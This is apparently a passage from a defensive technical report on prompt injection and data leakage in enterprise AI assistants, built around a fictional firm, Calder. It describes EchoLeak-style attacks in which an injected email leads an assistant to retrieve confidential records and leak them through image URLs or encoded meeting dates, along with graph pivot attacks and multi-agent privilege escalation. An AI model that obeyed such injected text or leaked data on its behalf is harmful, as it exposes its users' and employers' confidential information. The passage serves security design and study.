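Aim Labs also explained scope violations with a comparison to operating systems. Ravia compares the outsider's email to a program with few rights, and the language model to a "suid binary" which that program uses to do what it couldn't do itself. On Unix systems, a suid binary runs with the rights of its owner, not those of whoever starts it. For example, people can't edit the system's password file themselves, but they can change their passwords by starting a suid binary that can edit it.

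The comparison is accurate about the difference in rights, but a password program accepts only one narrow kind of request, every part of which its developers can check, while a language model accepts anything a person can write.

Ravia concedes that indirect prompt injection is the best existing category for EchoLeak but argues for a narrower one, by analogy with buffer overflows. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. A stack overflow is a buffer overflow in one region of memory, the stack. According to Ravia, having this narrower term was extremely important in developing the stack canary, a known value that a program places on the stack and later checks for damage. A more precise name for what happened in EchoLeak might likewise help people develop a defence specific to it.

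The flaw itself is probably old. Reddy and Gujral match Copilot's retrieval of the email to "broken access control", a standard category for ordinary web applications. Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Other researchers have coined new names for closely related failures. *AIRGuard* (2026) defines "authority confusion" as a failure in which an agent treats content under an attacker's influence as enough to justify an action with side effects.

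None of this refutes Ravia, because an old flaw can have a subtype worth naming. The weakness in the analogy is that a program can check whether a canary has changed, but nobody can tell from a finished answer whether untrusted text made the model use trusted data. To test for a scope violation, the software would have to label each piece of text by source and track its influence. Ravia's explanation of EchoLeak distinguishes only "inside" from "outside", and the software would need finer labels than these because the attacker in the Slack case had an account in the workspace. For now, "scope violation" is a useful description of what goes wrong, but the underlying flaw is the one Hardy described.

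### A rule based on authors

If the usual rule fails because it considers only the user, a stricter one can consider everybody whose text the model reads. Let A be the set of authors of all the text in the context, including the user who typed the request. The rule then becomes:

the assistant may use d only if every author in A may read d

David C cites an informal version from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that processes someone's text keeps only that person's privileges. Work that predates current assistants also supports tracking influence in this way. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) gave the first formal account of what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks, and related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data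 can influence trusted results.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt apply the strict rule to actions, such as sending an email or updating a record. An action is allowed only if everyone whose information influenced it has permission to take it. They compare this to Biba's low-water-mark rule, under which a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that level of trust. Their version instead keeps a list of the people whose information influenced the action.

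They prove that no action can then exceed the permissions of anyone who influenced it. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the software checks every action against current permissions and identifies every author whose text influenced the model. They make no claim about how much useful work the rule would still allow, and the evidence beyond the proof so far comes mainly from small formal models of the system.

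At Calder, the strict rule stops the attack. The stranger doesn't have permission to open any of the firm's internal records, so the assistant can use either the stranger's email or those records, but not both. When Nadia asks which cold rooms would suit a small hotel, the assistant can leave out the email with very little loss to its answer. The rule would also have prevented the Slack leak, because the attacker couldn't read the private channel that held the key.

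Bhatt and colleagues propose a similar rule that covers participants instead of authors. When Alice asks the assistant to write a reply to Bob, both of them must have access to everything it fetches, and so must Charlie if Bob copied him in. The two rules give the same result if Bob wrote the email and is the only person to receive the reply.

The two rules differ in a case like EchoLeak, where the employee was alone in a chat with Copilot. Bhatt and colleagues define a participant as a user involved in the interaction, which doesn't clearly include an outsider whose old email turns up in a search. The author rule includes that outsider, but it doesn't cover Charlie, who receives the reply but wrote nothing. A company that wanted both protections would have to check both authors and recipients.

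### What the strict rule would block

Suppose a hospital that has been Calder's customer for years emails Nadia to ask when its service contract ends and what the engineer found on the last visit. Nadia asks her assistant to draft a reply.

| Record | Nadia may open it | The hospital may open it | Needed for the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's service contract in Calder's files | Yes | No | Yes |
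| The engineer's report | Yes | No | Yes |
| Another customer's prices | Yes | No | No |
| The memo on how much to offer for the competitor | Yes | No | No |

The hospital has no account on Calder's systems, so the strict rule withholds all four records and the assistant can draft only a reply without the answers. The usual rule permits all four. Nadia needs a rule between the two, but Calder's permissions can't supply one because they record only who may open a file. For example, she is allowed to tell the hospital its end date over the telephone, but the permissions don't cover what staff may tell a customer.

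Calder could record that each customer may see its own contract and service reports. That would solve this example, but someone would have to sort the material in 4,000 customer accounts, where a contract may be next to a note about the largest discount Nadia can offer. The software would also need an accurate record of who wrote each piece of text. If a colleague pastes a customer's words into the CRM, the system may record the colleague as the author, and the strict rule then gives those words the colleague's rights.

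The rule also gets in the way of work among colleagues. Nadia's colleagues can't open her mailbox, so one passage from a technician's manual would prevent the assistant from using her emails in the same answer. With shared files, the loss depends on how many authors are involved. If each of n other authors can open a particular record with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them can is

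p^n

With four other authors and p = 0.8, that is about 0.41, so the assistant would lose access to more than half of the shared files Nadia can open. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because members of one team usually have access to many of the same folders. A single author from outside the company would still rule out every internal record.

Changing the order of work can reduce how often the rule blocks an action. In an example from Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, Ava has permission for an action and Ben does not. If the agent reads Ben's text first, the rule blocks Ava's action, but if it acts before reading Ben's text, it can finish Ava's task. Nadia's assistant could similarly finish an internal search before it opens any outside mail. This wouldn't help with the hospital's email, because the assistant has to read the email to know what to look up.

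### Less strict alternatives

Bhatt and colleagues would let the assistant use a record that Bob can't open if Alice consents. An assistant that sends replies without her review would have to leave the record out. Asking for her consent protects Alice better than showing her the finished draft. In their attack, she approved a draft containing an ordinary-looking date that concealed a project's revenue, but she would probably have objected if the assistant had asked to use the revenue figure in a reply to Bob.

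But Nadia would get such a question for almost every customer email. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who see too many confirmation requests start to approve them mechanically.

Siu and colleagues would allow an outsider's instruction if following it serves the user's task. When someone asks an agent to follow a recipe, the oven temperature is an outsider's instruction, but following it serves the task. Replying to an email is a harder case, because looking up whatever the sender asked about can seem to serve the task. Their framework therefore also requires that each source of information have permission to send it to its destination. This check would stop the revenue figure from reaching Bob, however relevant it seemed. Both tests depend on knowing what caused an action and where its information came from, and Siu and colleagues say existing software may be unable to meet these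 requirements perfectly.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests another option, which is to trust a source for some decisions but not others. If a user has already permitted an email to Alice, the company directory can supply her address. But if a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, the agent needs approval from someone with the authority to add recipients. At Calder, the hospital's email could determine which of the hospital's own records the assistant looks up, but it couldn't add another customer's records or a new recipient.

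This comes closest to how Nadia would handle the email herself, but Calder would have to decide in advance what each kind of source may influence. Restricting the form of a source's answer isn't enough. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a source that may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release. A "yes" can still result in confidential data leaving the company. Systems that track sources automatically can enforce some of these limits without relying on the model's judgement.

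### Whose rights the assistant uses

Nadia's assistant runs with her permissions, but companies also run assistants under other identities. That identity determines how much an attack exposes and who can carry it out.

Delegated permissions keep employees out of one another's files and limit an injected message to the company data that one person can read. That may still be a lot of data, and an injected email to the finance director may expose much more than one to Nadia.

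The limits can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who lets an agent summarise invoices from an inbox. A message in the inbox contains a request for payment, and the agent passes the request to a second agent without including its own read-only limit. The payment service receives valid credentials, with nothing to show that the request came from an email.

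With a shared service account, the assistant uses its own account for everyone's requests. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a similar default for agents, which act under a single identity with full access to all their tools and data. Unless other software checks who is asking, any employee can obtain whatever the account can open. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a user without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent looks them up using its own access rights. This is the same mistake as in the compiler case, and it requires neither an outsider nor an injected message.

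Such an account also makes a leak harder to trace. According to Surapani and colleagues, the large cloud providers' permission systems let the service that receives a request identify the agent, but not what the user had authorised.

An agent open to the public, such as a support chatbot, usually has no employee's permissions for an attacker to exploit. But an attacker can type instructions directly into it, read any leaked data in its answer, and try again. The agent can also give an honest customer the wrong data by accident. Siu and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that looks up one customer's account balance and later mentions it to another.

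| Identity | What an attack could reach at Calder | Who could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's delegated permissions | Her 30,000 messages, 4,000 customer accounts and 20,000 files | Anyone who can get text into those records |
| Shared service account with full access | All 4,000 customer accounts, all 50,000 files and any mailboxes the account covers | The same people, plus any employee who can use the assistant |
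| Public agent with its own account | Whatever Calder lets that account open | Anyone who can open the chat window |

A public agent is the easiest to attack but can be the least dangerous of the three. If Calder's public agent could open only published brochures and manuals, an attacker who took complete control of it would learn nothing confidential. But if Calder let it look up orders in the CRM without confirming who the customer was, a stranger could ask for any of the 4,000 accounts. Delegated permissions are the better choice for a general assistant like Nadia's, because she needs a wide range of records but the firm must still keep her out of the other 30,000 files. For a narrow task, such as answering questions about opening hours, an account with almost no rights is safer than an employee's account.

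## Enforcing document permissions inside the search index

Delegated permissions keep Nadia's assistant out of the 30,000 files she can't open only if the search enforces them. The search runs on an index, which holds a copy of the files' text, but the access lists are attached to the original files. The software that builds the index therefore has to copy each file's access list along with its text and keep the list current, and the search has to apply it.

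### Where permissions get lost

Indexing software usually labels each passage with the permissions of its source document. The labels can be lost when the software splits a document and passes on only the text. If a contract becomes 80 passages, all 80 need the contract's label, or the search has no permissions to check. The product must then make unlabelled passages available to everyone or to no one. Blocking them is safer, although whole documents may be missing from the results until someone finds the fault.

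Labels also go out of date. Suppose a manager at Calder notices that all staff can open the folder about buying a competitor, and restricts it at nine in the morning. If the index copies permissions only at night, the assistant can keep fetching the memo for the rest of the day, while the twelve salespeople ask about 240 questions. When a newly granted permission is slow to reach the index, a file stays hidden from someone who is allowed to read it, which is inconvenient but doesn't leak anything.

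*Accurate and Efficient Metadata Filtering in Pinecone's Serverless Vector Database* (Ingber and Liberty, 2025) describes a database in which metadata, the facts stored alongside an embedding, can change independently of the vector index. Restricting a folder there can be quick because its files don't need to be embedded again, but the file system still has to send the change to the database. A more careful design also checks each passage's permissions in the original system just before the passage enters the context, so five passages require five lookups. These lookups catch any permission that Calder has withdrawn since the last copy, but they can't bring back a file that the search left out because of an old label.

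Summaries need a label of their own. Some products summarise groups of documents ahead of time and index the results. A summary can reveal something from each of its sources, so only people who may open all of them should read it:

readers(summary) = readers(d₁) ∩ readers(d₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(dₙ)

Suppose a summary of a hospital's account draws on the service contract, which all twelve salespeople can open, and on a lawyer's letter, which only two directors can open. Only a director who can also open the contract should see the summary. If the software instead gives the summary the permissions of the sales folder where it is saved, every salesperson can read the lawyer's advice. With many sources, there may be nobody who can open them all, so it is safer to write the summary when someone asks for it, using only the records that person may read.

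An index can also leak without anyone running a search. Someone who steals a copy of the database gets its embeddings, which look like meaningless numbers, and can use a trained model to reconstruct the text, at least roughly. This attack is called embedding inversion. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval systems, traces the privacy problems of vector databases mainly to such leakage, despite a common belief that embeddings disguise the data. The review also found no work on protecting the original passages behind the embeddings. A thief who also gets those passages doesn't need inversion, so the attack matters more when a company keeps the text in-house and sends only the embeddings to an outside provider, assuming they reveal nothing. Permission filters can't help in either case, because they act on searches.

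### Filtering before or after the search

OpenFGA is an open-source project for checking permissions. Its *RAG Authorization* suggests either checking each search result against the user's permissions or listing everything the user may read and keeping only the results on that list. A database can also apply such a list before ranking, so that it ranks only passages the user may read.

The order affects how many results are left. Suppose Nadia asks why compressors keep failing in hospital cold rooms, and these are the ten best matches in Calder's document store:

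| Rank | File | Score | Nadia may open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confidential fault analysis | 0.91 | No |
| 2 | Compressor manual | 0.89 | Yes |
| 3 | Lawyer's letter to the compressor supplier | 0.88 | No |
| 4 | Insurance claim | 0.86 | No |
| 5 | Service report from a hospital | 0.84 | Yes |
| 6 | Board paper on the cost of repairs | 0.82 | No |
| 7 | Service report from another hospital | 0.80 | Yes |
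| 8 | Quotation for a new compressor | 0.79 | Yes |
| 9 | Personnel note about an engineer | 0.77 | No |
| 10 | List of spare parts | 0.75 | Yes |

With K = 5, software that filters after the search fetches the files ranked 1 to 5, discards the three Nadia isn't allowed to read and leaves her with two. Software that filters first returns five files she can read, ranked 2, 5, 7, 8 and 10. Filtering afterwards would give the same five if the software fetched ten files, but there is no way to tell in advance how many it needs to fetch.

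If a user may open a share s of the records, and permissions have nothing to do with relevance, then n fetched records leave about ns permitted ones. To end up with K, the software has to fetch about

n = K / s

Nadia can open 40% of the files, so the software has to fetch 12 or 13 on average to find five she can open. If it fetches only five, there is an 8% chance (0.6⁵) that it has to discard them all. Her real results would usually be better, because salespeople mostly ask about sales files, but they would be worse for a question like this one, which other departments have written more about.

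Filtering after retrieval also means the software handles forbidden text before discarding it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of measured defences, cites a test by Namboothiri in which this arrangement exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of basic queries. A working filter removes that text before the model reads it, so the figure probably counts how often forbidden passages entered the fetched list, not how often employees saw them. The list may still reach a log, a cache or an outside company's reranker before the filter runs.

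The survey recommends enforcing permissions as early as possible. It cites Budigi and Sirigiri, who had the database engine apply the permission rule to every row and cut leakage between customers of a shared system from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. If the percentage counts queries, that is a difference of only two queries. More generally, an engine applies the rule every time, whereas a programmer who has to add it to each search may forget. According to the survey, leakage returns when labels are imperfect or software has to infer permissions from ordinary language.

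Filtering first keeps out the lawyer's letter, but it has a small drawback for Calder because it also makes an injected message more likely to be retrieved. Suppose the same search covers Nadia's mailbox, which contains the stranger's email. If the software filters after fetching five results, the email has to score above 0.84 to be one of the five. If the software filters first, the email is ranked only against items Nadia may open and needs just 0.75.

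### Dividing the index by role

Many vector databases speed up search by linking each embedding to its close neighbours. A search moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the query. If it skips records the user isn't allowed to read, it may miss permitted records that can only be reached through them. If it passes through them, it takes time to examine records that it will then discard. A separate index for each role, such as salesperson or engineer, avoids both problems, but the database then has to store ten copies of a price list that ten roles may read.

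*HONEYBEE* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for a layout between these extremes. It starts with one partition that holds everything, then repeatedly takes the largest partition and moves some roles' documents into a new one. It chooses the roles whose move saves the most search time per unit of extra space. Documents that several roles share may end up in several partitions. The program stops when it reaches a space limit.

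The researchers tested HoneyBee with 1,000 invented users and 100 roles. In the main comparison, every layout had to reach 95% recall, meaning it returned 95% of the permitted results that an exhaustive search would find. When roles formed a company hierarchy and users could open 3.6% of the records on average, HoneyBee answered six times as fast as one shared index filtered after the search, but used 1.4 times the space. By the formula above, the shared index has to examine about 280 candidates to return ten results to a user with that much access. For searches returning 100 results, HoneyBee was up to 13.5 times as fast and used 1.24 times the space.

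HoneyBee helped much less when the researchers assigned permissions at random, running only 1.3 times as fast while using 1.9 times the space. When users held up to nine roles and could open 28.5% of the records on average, a shared index with a filter was about as fast as a separate index for each role. Nadia can open an even larger share of Calder's files, so Calder would probably gain little from dividing its index.

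*Don't Stir the Pot!* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, May 2026) describes VEDA, a more finely divided design that puts records with exactly the same permitted roles into one block. VEDA then copies some blocks into others, which takes extra space but keeps forbidden records out. When space runs short, it merges blocks, which takes no extra space but mixes in records that some roles can't open. A search starts with the unmixed indexes and looks deeper into a mixed one only if that index could still hold something closer to the query.

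With 10% extra space, VEDA was on average 9 to 43 times as fast as HoneyBee, depending on the data set. That was little extra space for HoneyBee, whose own best results used 24 to 40%, but VEDA also did less work per search than HoneyBee at larger space limits.

Employees may care more about getting complete results than fast ones. Han and colleagues tested queries unlike anything the user's role could open, such as a salesperson's question about a subject that mostly appears in legal files. VEDA's recall stayed at 99% or more, while HoneyBee and the filtered shared index fell to between 90 and 93%. One version of ACORN, a method that filters while it moves through the network, stayed below 40%.

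| Layout | Space compared with one index | Speed | Recall on the hardest queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared index, filtered after the search | 1 | Slowest in most tests | 90–93% |
| An index for every role | 3.5–7 (Zhong and colleagues); 5.3–15.1 (Han and colleagues) | Fast | At least 99% |
| HoneyBee | 1.24–1.4 in its best results | Up to 13.5 times the shared index | 90–93% |
| VEDA | 1.1 | 9–43 times HoneyBee at equal space | At least 99% |

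Both papers measure speed, space and completeness, but not secrecy. Their designs handle a withdrawn permission differently. HoneyBee filters the results from each partition, so an outdated layout doesn't by itself release a forbidden file. VEDA skips the filter in any index where the role may open everything, so it will return the affected records unless it moves them before the next search. Han and colleagues argue that dividing the index makes such changes easier, because each change affects only a few blocks. Removing a role's records from one large network can break its links and force a complete rebuild.

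### Following links past the check

Some assistants combine embedding search with a knowledge graph, a network of the people, companies and projects that the records mention. After the search finds some passages, the software retrieves others that contain the same names. This helps with questions whose answers are spread over several documents, but it can also retrieve passages that the permission filter would have blocked.

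At Calder, a search might return a service report that Nadia is allowed to read and that names the compressor supplier. In the graph, the supplier's entry links to every passage that mentions the supplier, including the lawyer's letter. The filter has checked only the report, so the search can follow these links to the letter without checking whether Nadia is allowed to read it.

In *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, Thornton (2026) measured how often retrieval returns items the user is not allowed to see. Embedding search alone returned none from the three collections, which contained no planted content.

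| Collection | Questions that fetched a forbidden item | Forbidden items per question | All items per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company records, 1,000 documents | 95.4% | 16.0 | 110 |
| Enron, 50,000 emails | 69.5% | 7.1 | 45 |
| Annual reports of 20 companies | 8.5% | 0.4 | 39 |

Every forbidden item was two links from a permitted passage. The first link led to a shared name, and the second led from that name to another department's passage. Passages had inherited labels from their documents, but the names had no labels because several departments' documents may mention the same supplier. Thornton compares the graph search to a confused deputy because it can read the whole graph but runs on behalf of a user who can't.

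The Enron rate probably overstates the danger. Thornton invented the permissions and counted any email from another department as forbidden, although 92% of the emails were labeled "public", so much of the leaked mail must have been routine. The rate also omits some leakage. The software gave the model each name's main relations, which could come from any department's documents, but Thornton treats these as neutral and doesn't count them.

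An attacker can also add links by planting passages that mention well-connected names, such as in a shared wiki they can access. Thornton planted between 9 and 20 such passages, and every test question then retrieved about 20 forbidden items. Questions about shared names had already retrieved 19 without any planting, so the attack added very little.

Thornton's remedy, called per-hop authorisation, checks every item that the links lead to against the employee's department and clearance. It cut the leakage to zero in all three collections and added less than a millisecond. The zero is almost guaranteed, because the check removes exactly the items that the measurement counts, using the same labels. The reduction in context is more informative. In the invented company, the context shrank from 110 items to about 56, still far more than the ten from embedding search alone. *A Survey of Secure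 Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that access controls of this kind commonly sacrifice some usefulness, speed or search quality.

Despite its name, the check in Thornton's software runs only after the search has followed all the links. If it stopped the search at each forbidden step, it would stop at the first name, because a name without a label fails the check, and the search would find few linked passages. Thornton proposes a better version but did not build it. It would label each name with the departments whose documents mention it, let the search pass through names that the employee's department uses, and check the passages at the end.

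### Letting the model enforce permissions

A company could try to avoid this work by telling the language model who is asking and what that person may see. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested this idea on databases. They gave a model the database's structure, its access rules, a user and a question. The model had to write a database query if the rules allowed it and refuse otherwise. The rules were exact, so a program could work out the right decision each time.

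The table shows how often each method permitted something it should have refused.

| Method | Short rules (about 2,700 characters) | Medium rules (8,000) | Long rules (22,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini decides and writes the query | 12.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o mini writes the query, then checks it in a separate step | 5.5% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on examples of the task | 8.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

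The figures for long rules need some caution because Klisura and colleagues also report that the two-step method caught 97% of the queries it should have refused, which doesn't fit with permitting 33% of them. For short rules, they report that it caught 95% and permitted 5.5%, which nearly agree. Even a 5.5% error rate would be far too high for salary records. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query anyway.

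In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) tested a model as a filter for document search, where it checked each question before the search and each answer after it. They had no company data, so they used descriptions of spells from *Dungeons & Dragons* as the documents and the game's character classes as the roles. For example, a wizard could read about fireballs but not about healing.

With the best of four small models, ARBITER made the right decision on 85% of 389 questions, compared with 91% for an ordinary filter that compared labels. Of the 261 questions that should have been blocked, ARBITER blocked 91% and let about 24 through, while the ordinary filter blocked 98% and let about five through. Based on the published rates, each also turned away roughly a quarter of the 128 permitted questions.

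Lorenzo and colleagues trace the ordinary filter's mistakes to the search, which missed some documents, and to the model that wrote the answers, which had already learned many spells in training. A company's unpublished contracts shouldn't be in the training data, so a label filter would probably leak less of them than it did of the game's spells. ARBITER also adds the user's role to the search query to help retrieve suitable documents. This changes the similarity scores, but a high score doesn't mean the user is allowed to see the document.

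All the models in both studies were small or are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. However, neither study included an attacker. A model that checks permissions has to read text, so an injected message could influence it too, and Klisura and colleagues warn that attackers easily get around safeguards based on prompts or output filters. Comparing two labels doesn't require reading text, and it gives the right answer whenever the labels are right. A model could be more useful for suggesting labels for documents that lack them, since a person can review the suggestions before anyone searches.

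### The limit that permissions set

If Calder's index enforces every permission correctly, an injected message's reach can't exceed what the employee may open:

reach(m) ⊆ readable(u)

This limit doesn't depend on the model resisting the message, because the forbidden text never enters the context.

An injected message can still act as it did in EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, within the limit of the user's own permissions. *Protection Is Not One Event* states that zero unauthorised retrieval does not show what happens when the user is authorised. The index will also reproduce any oversharing in the original permissions, such as a confidential folder that all staff can open.

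## How much data one message can reach

Nadia's permissions set an upper limit on what the stranger's email can expose, but a single attack would usually get far less. In one run, the assistant fetches only a small part of what she can access, and the exit channel may carry only some of that text. Accounts of these attacks tend to list everything an assistant may fetch, which wrongly suggests that an attacker could take it all at once.

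### Two bounds

Suppose the assistant runs B searches for one request, each search returns K passages, and no passage is longer than ℓ characters. Then

fetched text ≤ B × K × ℓ

If the exit channel carries C characters, the company text that gets out is also limited:

leaked text ≤ min(B × K × ℓ, C)

Suppose Calder raises K from 5 to 10, and the stranger's email makes Nadia's assistant run five searches. Passages are at most 1,500 characters long (about 250 words), and the average file has 30,000 characters. The data leaves in the address of an image, which carries 2,000 characters. Counting only the document store:

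| Amount | What limits it | At Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Text the assistant may fetch | Nadia's permissions | 20,000 files, or 600 million characters |
| Text it fetches in one run | Searches × passages × length | 5 × 10 × 1,500 = 75,000 characters |
| Text that gets out | The exit channel | 2,000 characters |

The run fetches at most one part in 8,000 of what Nadia can open, and one part in 300,000 gets out. The 50 passages come from at most 50 files, probably fewer, because several passages from one contract may match the same search.

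The numbers are invented, and a product's design can change any of them. If the model gets the whole section around a matching passage, ℓ is the length of that section. An answer with several images has several times the capacity of an answer with one. Some symbols take up three characters in a web address, which leaves less room for data, but a model can fit more in by summarising. If the assistant can send email, as the agents in ShareLeak and PipeLeak could, C may be so large that the number of searches becomes the limit instead.

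### Short secrets

Two thousand characters is only about 330 words, but the amount Calder plans to offer for its competitor takes up fewer than ten characters. A password or a customer's discount is just as short. An attacker who knows what to ask for may therefore need only one run and a way to send out a few characters.

Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, work out how narrow the exit can be. They measure the attacker's uncertainty about a secret S in bits, written H(S), where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If each answer leaks b bits on average, the attacker needs about

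H(S) / b

answers. A whole number between one and a million has about 20 bits of uncertainty, so 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to find it. The meeting date in Bhatt and colleagues' attack, which concealed a project's revenue, could carry about 8.5 bits if the attacker accepted any day of the year. Three such dates could convey the number.

In one simulation by Balashov and colleagues, an attacker reconstructed a 500-word confidential report with 90% accuracy over 20 turns, or about 25 words per turn. That attacker could question the assistant directly and adapt the questions to its answers. The stranger who wrote to Calder can't do this, and has to wait for Nadia to ask something that leads the assistant to retrieve the email.

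### Could one injection take years of email?

Noma claimed a much larger reach for GeminiJack, the attack that made Google's assistant run extra searches. According to Paganini, Noma said a single injection could have taken years of emails, a full calendar and entire document repositories. Paganini also reports that the data leaves in one ordinary web request.

Nadia's mailbox holds 30,000 messages. If they average 1,000 characters, copying all 30 million characters at 2,000 per run would take 15,000 runs. Even with no limit on how much each run could send out, it would still take 600 runs that each fetched 50 messages, with no message fetched twice.

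One planted message can act more than once, which may be what "a single injection" means. But if one question in a thousand retrieves the message, Nadia's 400 questions a month would leak an average of 800 characters a month, and leaking her whole mailbox would take more than 3,000 years. If every question retrieved it, that would take about three years.

Each run would also have to fetch something new, but the same instruction to search for "acquisition" returns mostly the same passages every time. To work through a mailbox, the attack must either record what it has already taken or rely on an attacker who sends new instructions after seeing each result, as in Reprompt and ChatMate.

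With more users, the attacker would collect text faster. Suppose 10,000 employees each ask 400 questions a month, and one question in a thousand retrieves a planted document shared with all of them. The attack would then run 4,000 times a month and yield up to 8 million characters. That text would arrive in fragments of up to 2,000 characters from thousands of people's records, with many duplicates and no complete mailbox.

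Usage also varies between users. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) reports that the average enterprise user has 36 AI conversations, while the top 5% have 144 or more and the bottom half have 12 or fewer. An injected message in the mailbox of a user in the top 5% would therefore have at least 12 times as many chances to be retrieved as one in the mailbox of a user in the bottom half. The figures cover AI tools in general, so the ratio may differ for an assistant like Nadia's.

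Noma's claim is reasonable as a description of what Gemini Enterprise was permitted to search, but very hard to believe of one run with one image. Paganini's account gives no count of records taken. The claim would be more plausible for an agent that works unattended for hours and can send email or upload files. With K = 10, such an agent could in principle go through Nadia's mailbox in 3,000 searches.

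Companies can build their own applications on Copilot's index through an interface that Microsoft limits to 200 requests per user per hour, with at most 25 results each. At 5,000 results an hour, an application could reach each of Nadia's 20,000 files in four hours if no result repeated. Microsoft's *Retrieve grounding data* explains that the interface returns extracts, not whole files. It covers files and connected systems but not mailboxes.

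### What Microsoft and Google say their assistants search

Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists emails, files, chats, meetings and connected business applications as sources, limited to what the user already has permission to access. Copilot's access to this data is on by default for employees with a Copilot licence, and they can turn it off. The page does not give a limit on how many searches or passages Copilot may use for one question.

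Some records are outside Copilot's index. Microsoft lists shared, delegated and archived mailboxes as unsupported, so Copilot can't automatically search a colleague's mailbox through the index just because an employee can open it. Administrators can exclude individual SharePoint sites, but they can't turn the index off.

The range of sources Copilot can search keeps changing. Microsoft (2026) told administrators that from late May Copilot would also draw on private communities and events, with no way to disable this. Restricted SharePoint Search, one of the stricter controls, limits Copilot's SharePoint results to a list of approved sites. Orchestry, which sells Microsoft 365 management software, says that Microsoft will retire it on 31 January 2027. Content it excluded will then become searchable again, unless the company moves to another control or corrects the permissions first.

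Gemini's scope is similar. Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence with admin controls* (2026) says Gemini draws on Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive without the user having to supply context. *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features*, also from Google, adds that answers use only content the user can already view. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s Workspace Intelligence promises privacy while running on your data* (2026), the supported sources are on by default, and a change can need up to 48 hours to take effect.

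An administrator can turn off a source such as Drive. Gemini then stops searching Drive on its own, though an employee can still add a particular file to a request. This should considerably reduce how much data an injected message can reach, because an instruction to search Drive for "salary" would find nothing. Employees would also lose Drive searches, which are a large part of what the assistant is for.

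### How much is open to everyone

Permissions protect a company only if they are reasonably tight. Oversharing means that more employees can open a record than need it, as with Calder's folder about the planned purchase. The available measurements suggest that oversharing is common, but they come mainly from companies that sell a remedy.

Cyera's *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* (2026) draws on assessments of hundreds of Microsoft 365 environments. Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* for the second half of 2025 uses data gathered from the company's customers between January and June 2025. *Proactive Steps Needed to Mitigate AI's Impact on Data Security*, from CPABC, the professional body for accountants in British Columbia, repeats figures that appear to come from Varonis.

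| Source | What it counted | Result per organisation | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyera | Sensitive files open to every employee | More than 23,000 in a "typical" environment | Data security |
| Concentric AI | Sensitive records shared without restrictions | About 2 million on average | Data security and governance |
| CPABC (apparently from Varonis) | Sensitive folders open to all employees | More than 25,000 on average | Data security (Varonis) |

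The results differ widely, partly because some count records and others count files or folders, and each company decides for itself what is sensitive. Cyera doesn't say how large a typical environment is. Concentric AI removed outliers, and it raised its average by also leaving out every value below 1,000, assuming those customers had already fixed the problem.

Concentric AI also reports that Copilot accessed almost 3 million sensitive records per organisation in those six months. It counted slightly more than 3,000 user interactions with Copilot per organisation, or roughly 1,000 sensitive records per interaction. At 25 results per search, that would take 40 searches per interaction, with every result a sensitive record. "Accessed" therefore probably has a wider meaning here, perhaps including background indexing, and the figure shouldn't be read as the number of records that reached a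 model's context.

Copilot doesn't always find files that every employee may open. According to Microsoft, a link that works for everyone in a company doesn't put the file in the company-wide index. The file enters an employee's own index only after that employee uses the link. Counts of such links therefore overstate what an injected message could get from Copilot. This limit doesn't protect a folder like Calder's, whose permissions are themselves open to all staff.

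Oversharing has a smaller effect on the size of a leak than these totals suggest, because B × K × ℓ stays the same however many files are open. It mainly makes the returned passages more useful to an attacker. If Calder had 200 overshared files about salaries, a search for "salary" would return ten passages from them. If Calder then fixed 150 of the files, the same search could still return ten passages from the other 50. A partial clean-up may therefore do little against a single broad search, but it does more against repeated searches and against an attacker who wants a particular file that has been fixed. It makes sense to start with the few subjects whose exposure would do the most damage.

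### The CoreView survey

CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (21 July 2026) reports that 66% of enterprises had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment because they feared it would expose confidential SharePoint data. The share was 73% among top executives and vice presidents, and 60% among managers.

CoreView surveyed 279 people who make decisions about IT, security or infrastructure, 86% of them in the United States. If the sample were random, the 66% could be off by up to about six points in either direction by chance. CoreView doesn't say how it found its respondents, which could skew the figure more than chance would. It also counts delays and cancellations together, although waiting a month for a permissions check is very different from giving up Copilot. CoreView sells a product for cleaning up SharePoint permissions, and its chief executive recommends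 it in the announcement.

The survey's 73% figure is also hard to interpret, because two sources report it differently. According to CoreView's announcement, 73% are concerned that AI is already revealing sensitive information inside their organisations. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, applies the figure only to respondents whose organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot deployments, and gives this concern as their reason.

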